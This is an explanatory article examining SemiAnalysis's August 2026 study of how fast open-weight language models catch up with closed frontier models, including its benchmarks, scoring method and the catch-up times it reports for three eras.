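# Are Open AI Models Catching Up with Closed Ones? SemiAnalysis's August 2026 Comparison

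## The question SemiAnalysis asked and the answer it gave

Developers release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, which means that the models run only on the developer's machines or those of licensed partners, and customers pay for replies but can't get a copy of the model. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish the model as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. Anyone can download the file, run it on suitable hardware and train it further. The exact term is "open-weight model", because the developer often keeps the training data and code private, but people in the industry usually say "open model" or, more loosely, "open-source model".

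The closed frontier is the best closed model available to the public on a given date, and open models have mostly trailed it. The size of the gap matters to companies choosing what to buy, to investors in the closed developers, and to governments worried about what a freely downloadable model could do. On 21 August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Evan Cloutier, Max Kan, Jordan Nanos and Dylan Patel, which tries to measure that gap. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took in each to score as well as the era's first leading closed model.

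In the early scaling era (2022 to 2024), when developers improved models mostly by making them larger and training them on more text, open models took about 19.7 months to catch up with closed ones. In the reasoning era (2024 to 2025), which began when OpenAI released a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, they took 8.5 months. In the agentic era (2025 onward), in which models carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, they took 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis summarizes the trend by saying that with each generation open models take "half as long to catch up".

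SemiAnalysis divides its comparison into eras, rather than drawing one line from 2022 to 2026, because benchmarks stop separating the leading models as models improve. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models face the same test. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school maths problems in words. It was once hard enough to tell good models from poor ones, but developers improved their models until nearly all of them could solve it. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm that follows software developers, calls a benchmark "saturated" when all or most models have effectively solved it, and counts GSM8K as one.

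Benchmarks can saturate quickly. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a model card from the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on tasks at a computer's command line. Five models from five developers, some open and some closed, score between 87.9 and 88.8. On the harder version 3.0, GLM-5.3 scores 28.3 and the best closed model in the table scores 34.6. Someone who looked only at the older version would conclude that open models had caught up.

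If Cloutier and colleagues had used a single benchmark for all four years, open models would have seemed to catch up simply because closed models had no more points to gain. They therefore picked four benchmarks for each era and averaged them into a composite score. They think the gap opens when a leading closed developer makes a research advance, then narrows as others work out what it did and copy it, until the next advance. They start timing when the gap opens, so they measure how long open models take to recover, not how far behind those models are at a typical moment.

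### The summer of 2026

The article came at the end of five eventful weeks. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks the model's overall performance below that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading closed models, and reports "a noticeable gap in user experience".

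Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, however, reported that Kimi K3 had beaten both of those models in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as planned.

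GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. Its developer, Z.ai, is the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). This time the company held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The company released the weights on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had named GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as evidence of a "breakout period" for open models.

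On the day of publication, one of the two models the article featured most prominently was not yet open in the strict sense. This does not affect the three catch-up times, which are based on earlier models. But the choice between announcement date and download date matters more as the intervals shrink. The two weeks between them hardly matter in an interval of 19.7 months, but they are about a tenth of one lasting 4.8 months.

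Open models can be hard to run on your own hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Cornelißen also points out that GLM-5.3 does not carry the MIT licence, a very permissive licence that Z.ai used for the previous version, GLM-5.2. Businesses without the hardware can rent an open model from a hosting company, and a great many do. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one such host, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's paid developer service handled at the end of March.

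Figures like these revived an old fear about the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. If an open model is nearly as good as theirs and several firms can host it, customers might treat models as a commodity, distinguished only by price, and those profits would shrink. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) described the same fear, which began when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and shook stock markets. R1 cost $0.55 per million tokens read and $2.19 per million written. Kimi K3, the open model that revived the fear in 2026, launched at $3 and $15, several times R1's prices.

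SemiAnalysis argues that open models have become more useful since R1. It writes that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Liu (2026), in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, found renewed doubts about Silicon Valley's costly strategy, but also analysts who expected demand for computing power to keep rising.

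### Score gap, lag and catch-up time

People who say that open models are "catching up" may mean any of three quantities. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open model on one date. An open model's lag is the number of months since the closed frontier first reached that model's score. SemiAnalysis measured the catch-up time, which is the number of months from the release of an era's first leading closed model to the release of the first open model that matches it.

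The terms are easy to confuse. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, calculates a lag in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and then describes it as the time open models took to catch up. An invented example shows how the numbers can differ. Suppose closed developers release models A, B and C over a year, each scoring ten points higher than the last, and an open model X then matches B's score. Suppose also a second year in which everything happens twice as fast.

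| | Slow year | Fast year |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model A, 50 points | 1 January | 1 January |
| Closed model B, 60 points | 1 May | 1 March |
| Closed model C, 70 points | 1 September | 1 May |
| Open model X, 60 points | 1 October | mid-May |
| Catch-up time (from A to X) | 9 months | 4½ months |
| Lag (from B to X) | 5 months | 2½ months |
| Score gap (C minus X) | 10 points | 10 points |

In the slow year, X is the first open model to match A, nine months after A came out. X's lag is shorter than this catch-up time because X is better than A, and the closed frontier stood at 60 points only five months earlier. In the fast year, both the lag and the catch-up time halve. Yet in mid-May of that year the best open model is ten points behind the best closed one, the same gap as in October of the slow year. The open developers have kept pace with a faster frontier, which is an achievement,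 but they have not narrowed the gap.

Conversely, if closed developers stopped improving for a year, an open model could come within a point of the frontier and still be twelve months behind.

Which measure matters depends on the purpose. The gap in months is the right measure for somebody worried about how soon a dangerous ability, such as hacking, will appear in a downloadable model after it first appears in a closed one. A firm deciding whether to pay for the best closed model cares more about the gap in points.

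Cloutier and colleagues report that the average interval between releases by the leading closed developers fell from 213 days in the early scaling era to 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the agentic era. Measured in these intervals, catch-up times show no downward trend. Open models matched the first leader after about 2.8 release intervals in the early scaling era, 2.2 in the reasoning era and 2.9 in the agentic era. Releases are a crude unit because one new model may be a great advance and the next only a cheaper version of it, so this arithmetic cannot establish that the score gap stayed the same. But it does mean that the halving of catch-up times, taken alone, is weak evidence that open developers are gaining on the frontier.

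The evidence from 2026 on the score gap is mixed. On the capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the best open models have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, with a score gap of 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On SemiAnalysis's composite, the gap may have closed altogether by August. SemiAnalysis writes that Kimi K3 "may score higher than Fable 5" on the composite, though its writers still prefer Fable for their daily work.

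### Who was asking

Dylan Patel started SemiAnalysis in 2020 as a one-man venture and is now its chief executive and chief analyst, according to SemiAnalysis' *Dylan Patel*. The firm covers the semiconductor and AI industries, from chipmaking equipment to AI models, and is influential in them. In The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, Abram Brown describes Patel as a hybrid of media, technology and investing. Brown reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, praised a SemiAnalysis chip test on stage at Nvidia's annual summit after the company's products had come top in it. A few days later, Patel published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's next chips.

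Besides its newsletter, SemiAnalysis sells consulting and industry models. One of these, the *Tokenomics Model*, is directly relevant to comparing open and closed AI. This workbook, sold separately, estimates the revenue and profit of AI businesses for investors, corporate finance teams and policymakers. Cloutier and colleagues refer their readers to it twice. Kan works on the team behind it, according to *SemiAnalysis Tokenomics* (Fireside Alpha, 2026), a summary of a discussion that Nanos hosted.

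SemiAnalysis has also been publicly optimistic about Anthropic, one of the companies with the most to lose if open models catch up. In an article on Anthropic's profits, the firm called it "a base-case possibility" that Anthropic, if it keeps executing well, becomes the first company worth $6 trillion. It is hard to say which way this optimism would push the measurements. A finding that open models catch up ever faster is awkward for anyone who shares it. Any effect is more likely to appear in the interpretation, where SemiAnalysis says early on that the result is less bad for closed developers than readers might think.

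Only paying subscribers can read their full argument for that. Anyone can read the method, the results for the three eras and two reservations: benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work, and safety testing may delay closed releases. The paid part starts at the heading "The Upcoming Era", where the authors begin projecting the gap forward.

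## How SemiAnalysis turns benchmark results into one score

Cloutier and colleagues turn raw test results into one score per model in six steps. They divide the years since 2022 into eras, choose the leading open and closed models of each era, choose four benchmarks per era, run the models on them, rescale the results so that the best result on each benchmark is 100, and average the four. Every step involves some judgement, even the averaging, which assumes that the four benchmarks matter equally.

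### Dividing the eras and choosing the models

SemiAnalysis uses separate eras to work around saturation. For the same reason, the project behind the command-line test Terminal-Bench drops a task once every model of the latest generation solves it in all five of five attempts.

RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) instead followed the same six benchmarks, including GSM8K, over the whole period, which gives a continuous record for each test. But RedMonk had to leave out newer, harder tests because they had no history to plot, and it relied largely on scores that developers had reported themselves. SemiAnalysis's tests were hard enough for the models of each era, but they don't provide a continuous record.

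SemiAnalysis also has to decide where one era stops and the next begins. It defines eras more by the kind of model than by date. Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, in the early scaling era, although OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, three months before. The start of the agentic era is harder to place. Anthropic made its coding agent Claude Code generally available in May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Cloutier and colleagues start the era at Opus 4.5 because, they say, most AI experts do so, citing the model's reliability. Starting at Claude Code would have meant timing open developers from six months earlier and against a weaker model.

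SemiAnalysis concedes that choosing a single best open model and a single best closed model at a given time is subjective. It followed what it calls the general consensus among AI experts, and where experts disagreed, as they did over Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, it tested both. Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, a company that makes tools for training and testing models, helped with the choices. The true catch-up time is shorter than the reported one if SemiAnalysis overlooked an open model that had already matched the leader, and longer if it overlooked an earlier closed leader.

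### The twelve benchmarks

Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity". They kept Humanity's Last Exam despite its known faults because it had no close substitute. They left out SWE-bench Pro, a popular coding test that is also flawed, because DeepSWE measures much the same thing.

| Era | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Early scaling | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro |
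| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond, AIME 2026, SimpleQA Verified, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Agentic | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE |

**Early scaling.** These tests have short answers that a program can check. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems, each with a single number as its answer. Training on similar problems helps a lot. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a small model's score rose from 44.6% to 68.2% after training on imitation GSM8K problems and worked solutions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

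HumanEval, introduced by Chen, Tworek and colleagues in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 tasks. In each, the model writes a small Python program from a description, and the tester runs it against a set of checks. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) defines the usual score, pass@k, as the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts passes every check, so pass@1 allows a single attempt. The original checks were too few to catch every faulty program. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) reports that a later version, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many checks, and that testers who used it found they had often overrated models.

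TriviaQA is older than any chatbot in the comparison. To test reading comprehension, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected 95,000 questions and answers from trivia enthusiasts and separately gathered documents containing the evidence. People who test language models usually withhold the documents, so the model has to answer from memory. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (November 2024) described the test as saturated.

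MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. It offers ten possible answers per question instead of four and includes more college-level problems. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) shows that the gap between two strong models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, was one percentage point on MMLU and nine on MMLU-Pro.

**Reasoning.** GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right after spending more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access. Experts got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions they later judged to be flawed. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

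The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. According to UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026*, the benchmark consists of the year's two papers, with 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. This makes answers easy to mark and guessing almost useless, but 30 problems is a very small test.

In SimpleQA Verified, the model must answer short factual questions without looking anything up. It differs from the other benchmarks in the reasoning era because it tests whether a model has stored a fact. The original SimpleQA had 4,326 questions, some with wrong reference answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes how researchers filtered and corrected these to produce a set of 1,000.

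More than a thousand experts contributed the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on subjects from algebraic geometry to classical ballet. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) say in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, an earlier SemiAnalysis article, that four fifths of the questions need an exact short answer and the rest are multiple choice. They also cite a study which found that 30% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that contradicted peer-reviewed literature. A model that answers those questions correctly may therefore be marked wrong.

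**Agentic** benchmarks require the model to complete a task, usually over many steps. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task as having a written instruction, a sealed-off computer environment, a set of automatic checks and a reference solution. The model might have to compile a program, configure a server or train a small model.

Version 2.1 was made to correct the many faulty tasks in version 2.0. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports fixing 28 of the 89. Some had broken because outside software had changed, and others didn't allow enough time or memory for a correct approach. One task asked for a database query in one dialect but was checked against another. Z.ai, whose GLM models appear in SemiAnalysis's comparison, contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes. It is slightly awkward for a ranked developer to help repair the test, but the repairs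 hardly changed the order. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

BrowseComp-Plus tests research by giving the model a difficult question that requires finding and combining evidence from several documents. In the original BrowseComp, the model searched the live web, which keeps changing, so two models tested a month apart did not face quite the same task. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of documents. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes the collection as a mixture of documents that people have checked for the evidence and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't contain the answer. Using a fixed collection makes the comparison fairer, but *CAFE* (2026) points out that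 live search is closer to real browsing.

In τ³-banking, the model plays a bank's customer-service agent, and another language model plays the customer. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a card. The bank's rules, together with the customer's transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead. The agent must discover this in a collection of 698 documents, and some of the tools it needs are mentioned only there. An average task requires about 19 documents and nine to ten tool calls. The tester then compares the bank's database with what it should contain, so the agent earns nothing for a polite and plausible conversation if the wrong card is still active.

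When the test was released, the best model completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks. Even when the researchers gave models the right documents, the best result was only 39.7%. Shi and colleagues generated much of the document collection with four closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two models that open developers had to match in the agentic era. If models perform better on text they generated, those two had a small advantage and SemiAnalysis's catch-up time is slightly too long, though nobody has shown that they had this advantage.

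DeepSWE, from the startup Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks across 91 open-source projects and five languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so a model can't have learned them from public code. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that it separates leading models far more clearly than SWE-bench Pro, where their scores had bunched together.

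DeepSWE has also had early problems. In May 2026, *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) ran the benchmark's reference solutions through its own checks, and four of the 113 failed. Datacurve revised the test in June, removing unreliable checks and marking each solution in a clean environment. Most results moved by a few points, according to the release note (DeepSWE, 2026), but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

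### Tests younger than the models

Several of the twelve tests did not exist when developers released the models that SemiAnalysis ran on them.

| Benchmark | Published | Compared with the models tested |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, HumanEval, GSM8K | 2017 to 2021 | Before all of them |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | After GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral; before Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | Before all of them |
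| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | After o1-preview; the same month as DeepSeek R1 |
| SimpleQA Verified | September 2025 | After o1-preview, R1 and the May 2025 update of R1 |
| AIME 2026 | February 2026 | After every reasoning-era model |
| BrowseComp-Plus | August 2025 | Before all of them |
| τ³-banking | March 2026 | After Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2; before Kimi K2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE | May 2026 | After Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6; before GLM-5.2 |

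Models are less likely to have memorised a later test. If the questions and answers are on the web when a developer collects training data, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. *MathArena*, a project that tests models on each new mathematics contest as it appears, found strong signs of this in results on the 2024 AIME papers. Art of Problem Solving's *2026 AIME I* dates the first 2026 paper to February 2026, nine months after the last open model that matters for the reasoning era, so neither the open nor the closed models can have seen the problems in training.

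A benchmark's publication date can make the protection look stronger than it is, because some of the material may already have been public. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up selection from a test that had been public since late 2024, before R1 came out. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, 61 of them unchanged from version 2.0.

When a test comes out partway through an era, later models could have trained on it, but earlier ones can't have. GPT-3.5 Turbo predates MMLU-Pro, while Llama 3.1 came out a month after the test and DeepSeek V3 six months after. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out before three of the four agentic tests, and GLM-5.2 came out after all four. Any memorisation would help the later, open model and shorten the catch-up time. The effect is probably small for GLM-5.2, which came out only a few weeks after DeepSWE.

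Late tests are also poor evidence of what people thought at the time. Cloutier and colleagues say their first four benchmarks "helped define SOTA at the time" (state of the art) of Llama 2, but one of the four, MMLU-Pro, appeared almost a year after Llama 2. An analyst who picks a test years later also knows what happened afterward, and has no launch-day scores to check the new results against. For AIME, these drawbacks seem acceptable to me.

 

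### Running the tests

Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves with Prime Intellect's software, which gives every model the same tasks and grades the results the same way. They took the remaining scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and from Datacurve's DeepSWE leaderboard. Where a chart mixes their own scores with another tester's, they followed that tester's rules.

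Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends otherwise. Ordinary models may write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, and reasoning models may write as many as their developers allow.

Cloutier and colleagues tried to test open models under the conditions at their release. They used hardware and versions of vLLM (a program for running open models) from that time, along with each developer's recommended settings. This prevents later software improvements from raising an old model's score. For closed models, they used pinned versions, which are fixed copies that the developer keeps available after updating the main service.

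Scores also depend on how much a model is allowed to reason before it answers. On the revised DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 54% at medium effort and 67% at the highest setting.

On agentic tasks, the harness can matter as much as the model. When Buchanan and colleagues kept the same OpenAI model but replaced OpenAI's own harness, Codex, with a neutral one, Terminus 2, accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points. A larger time budget for each task closed the gap, so the model could do the work but had been running out of time. Time limits are a particular worry when comparing open and closed models, because an open model's speed depends on who runs it and on what hardware.

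DeepSWE runs every model through the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. Datacurve claimed that this harness matches or beats the developers' own, but Kim objected that the evidence was one run on ten tasks. A common harness is the fairest way to compare models, but it leaves out the developers' harnesses, which are part of what customers pay for. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on their tests without being better to use, and they attribute this to Anthropic's superior harness.

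### Scaling and averaging

Raw percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, since 50% may be a poor result on GSM8K and an excellent one on τ³-banking. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide each result by the best result that any model of the era achieved on the same benchmark. If a model's four raw results are s₁ to s₄, and the era's best results on those benchmarks are M₁ to M₄, then

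composite score = 100 × (s₁/M₁ + s₂/M₂ + s₃/M₃ + s₄/M₄) / 4

A model would score 100 only if it were the best of its era on all four. Dividing by the best result helps account for faulty questions. Kan and colleagues point out that the highest achievable score is usually below 100%, and cite an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the original MMLU contain errors. Such errors lower every model's raw score, including the best score used as the divisor.

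The drawback is that a model's composite score depends on other models, including ones released later, which can reverse a ranking. In an invented example with two tests, model A scores 80 and 20, and model B scores 70 and 28.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | 80 and 20 | 70 and 28 |
| Composite if the best results are 80 and 28 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| Composite if the best results are 80 and 90 | 61.1 | 59.3 |

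At first, A has the best result on the first test and B has the best on the second. A gets 100 on the first test and 71.4 on the second (20 divided by B's 28), and B gets 87.5 and 100, so B is ahead. Then a new model scores 90 on the second test. A's 20 now converts to 22.2 and B's 28 to 31.1. B's lead on that test shrinks from 28.6 points to 8.9, while A's lead on the first test stays at 12.5. A moves ahead overall, although neither model has changed or been retested.

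This can happen only when each model is ahead on at least one of the four tests. If their composite scores are also close, the date on which the open model "caught up" may depend on a model released later. The agentic era is still running, so its scores are provisional, unlike those of the earlier eras.

Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by averaging results on fixed scales with fixed weights, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. Another solution is to use the geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the n results and taking the nth root. In the example, the geometric mean is 40 for A and 44.3 for B, and B stays ahead by the same proportion whatever the best results are. However, a model that scores zero on one test gets zero overall.

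Dividing by the best result also gives the tests unequal influence, despite their equal weights. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists a top score of 87.4%, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists one of 51.3%. If those were the era's best results, an extra percentage point would raise the composite by about 0.49 points on τ³-banking and 0.29 on Terminal-Bench. This is partly reasonable, because a point on a harder test is usually harder to gain. But it also magnifies noise when the best score is low. Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026) introduced a later SemiAnalysis benchmark in November, on which the best model scored 12%, so one raw point would count as more than eight after scaling.

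Multiple-choice tests have the opposite problem. Guessing earns 25% on GPQA Diamond. If the era's best result were 80%, guessing would score 31 out of 100 after scaling, which leaves 69 points to separate the models. Guessing earns almost nothing on AIME, so differences between models count for more there.

Small differences between composites are not very reliable. One AIME problem is worth at least 0.8 points of the composite. Datacurve reports GPT-5.5's DeepSWE score as 67%, plus or minus six points. That margin is worth about two points of the composite if the era's best result is Claude Fable 5's 70%. Two models with the same composite may also be good at quite different things, which is why Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single number.

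Scores from different eras can't be compared, because both the tests and the models that define 100 have changed. Cloutier and colleagues still make such a comparison once, between the 12.1-point gap at the start of the reasoning era and the 35.8-point gap at the start of the previous era. Because the two gaps are on different scales, the smaller number doesn't show that open models had come closer. Gaps measured in months at least use the same unit in every era.

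## How long open models took in each of the three eras

SemiAnalysis's three catch-up times match the public release dates. Open models took 601 days (19.7 months) to catch up in the early scaling era, 258 days (8.5 months) in the reasoning era and 147 days (4.8 months) in the agentic era. But these totals depend on the start dates chosen, and in the first two eras SemiAnalysis seems to count from a date before the release of the model it scored. In each era, it is also somewhat uncertain which open model caught up first.

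Epoch AI's capability index is a useful check because it places nearly all of these models on one scale built from many benchmarks. Its uncertainty ranges typically span seven to twelve points, so a difference of a point or two between models means little. The index also measures general capability, while SemiAnalysis's composite for the agentic era covers only agents' work.

### Early scaling: from ChatGPT to Llama 3.1

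OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Cloutier and colleagues call Llama-2-70B, which Meta released on 18 July 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier, but its composite score of 39.9 is 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. The French company Mistral raised hopes with Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, but open models didn't close the gap until 23 July 2024, when Meta released Llama-3.1-405B, which scores 86.

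The era's other closed model to match was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which scores 95.5. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close that September with about a sixth as many parameters as Meta's model. DeepSeek V3 followed in December with 94.1, and SemiAnalysis says it matched GPT-4o, seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release. V3 scored 1.4 points lower, which is well within the noise of four benchmarks, so calling it a match is reasonable. It also shows that SemiAnalysis doesn't always require the open model to score higher.

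Open models could catch up more easily in this era because closed models improved little. Cloutier and colleagues say that the frontier rose little beyond GPT-4, and that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. Epoch AI's scores also show little improvement, with 126.0 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 128.9 for GPT-4o, released 14 months later.

The opening gap is also measured against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was no longer the closed frontier, because GPT-4 had been on sale for four months when Meta released Llama 2. Cloutier and colleagues later describe the opening gap as one between Llama 2 and GPT-4, but their 35.8-point figure compares Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 2 was about 5 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13 behind GPT-4, so open models were further from the frontier in mid-2023 than the composite suggests.

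The figure of 19.7 months depends on counting from ChatGPT's launch. Developers could not use GPT-3.5 Turbo directly until 1 March 2023, when OpenAI added it to its API, the paid service for programmers. Counting from that date shortens the catch-up time to 16.8 months. I think ChatGPT's launch is the better starting point, because OpenAI presented Turbo as the model that ChatGPT was already running, and rival developers could see what it did from the first day.

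The GPT-3.5 score may come from a later version of the model. Epoch AI scores only two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2023 and January 2024. If SemiAnalysis tested one of those, it starts counting about a year before the tested model existed. It's unclear whether this makes the measured time too long or too short, since updates don't always improve a model. Epoch AI gives the January version 114.2 points, down from 117.9 for the November one.

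A more important question is whether Llama-3.1-405B was the first open model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. It beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by more than ten composite points, which suggests that a weaker open model could have matched the older model earlier. Llama 3 70B is an obvious candidate. Meta released it on 18 April 2024, three months before Llama-3.1-405B, and it scores 122.7 on Epoch AI's index, above both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues go from Mixtral to Llama-3.1-405B without mentioning Llama 3 70B.

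If Llama 3 70B also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemiAnalysis's four tests, the catch-up time falls to 16.6 months from ChatGPT's launch, or 13.6 from the Turbo API release. Epoch AI rates Mixtral level with the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which would mean 12.4 months from ChatGPT's launch, but SemiAnalysis tested Mixtral and evidently found that it fell short. Someone would have to run Llama 3 70B on the same four tests to know whether it passed, but 19.7 months looks like the upper end of the plausible range.

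By Epoch AI's scores, Llama-3.1-405B was the first open model to pass the original GPT-4, 16.3 months after that model's release. The composite's emphasis on GPT-3.5 obscures this. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train Llama-3.1-405B, nearly twice its estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek used less than a tenth as many operations as Meta to train V3, which scores higher than Llama-3.1-405B.

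### Reasoning: from o1-preview to the updated R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Llama-3.1-405B. DeepSeek followed with R1 on 20 January 2025, which Cloutier and colleagues put 12.1 points behind o1. Meta's next open model, Llama 4 Maverick, was a disappointment when it came out in April. It scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, almost seven points below R1. DeepSeek released an updated R1, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025, and it closed the initial gap with a composite score of 78.

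The 12.1-point opening gap is the gap to R1, which came out more than four months after o1-preview and was the first open model to come near it. When o1-preview was released in September 2024, the best open models were Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-72B, neither of which was a reasoning model. The opening gap in the early scaling era is likewise the gap to Llama 2, which Meta released seven and a half months after ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis's opening gaps therefore show how well the first serious open rival did, and part of the catching up has already happened by the time that rival is released.

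OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, then the full version in ChatGPT on 5 December and for developers on 17 December. SemiAnalysis counts its 8.5 months from the preview, but its article mostly refers to "o1", and there are two reasons to suspect that the score comes from the full version.

R1 does not seem to have been behind o1-preview at all on a broader set of tests. Epoch AI gives o1-preview 136.0 points, R1 139.9 and the full o1 142.8. R1's 12.1-point deficit in SemiAnalysis's comparison fits the full o1 better, though SemiAnalysis used only four benchmarks and R1 may have done badly on one of them. OpenAI also withdrew o1-preview from its API in July 2025, before two of the four reasoning benchmarks, SimpleQA Verified and AIME 2026, came out, so SemiAnalysis would have needed some other way to run the preview on them.

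The choice changes the interval considerably:

| Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 5.7 months |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |

SemiAnalysis uses the first row. The second row is right if SemiAnalysis scored the full o1 and one counts from the release of the model that open developers had to match. The third row follows from Epoch AI's scores, in which the original R1 already scored higher than o1-preview.

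There is still a case for 8.5 months, because SemiAnalysis wants to measure how long other developers need to reproduce an advance, and they could start once the preview showed it was possible. But then the measurement should end when an open model matches the preview's score. If SemiAnalysis combined the preview's date with the full version's score, it made open developers look slower than they were.

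"Matched" may be slightly generous here as well. R1-0528 scores 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, about half a point below the full o1. The first open model clearly above the full o1 is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 25 July 2025, which would make the catch-up time 7.6 months from the full o1's launch. But half a point is far too little to show that R1-0528 was worse, so I would not put much weight on this.

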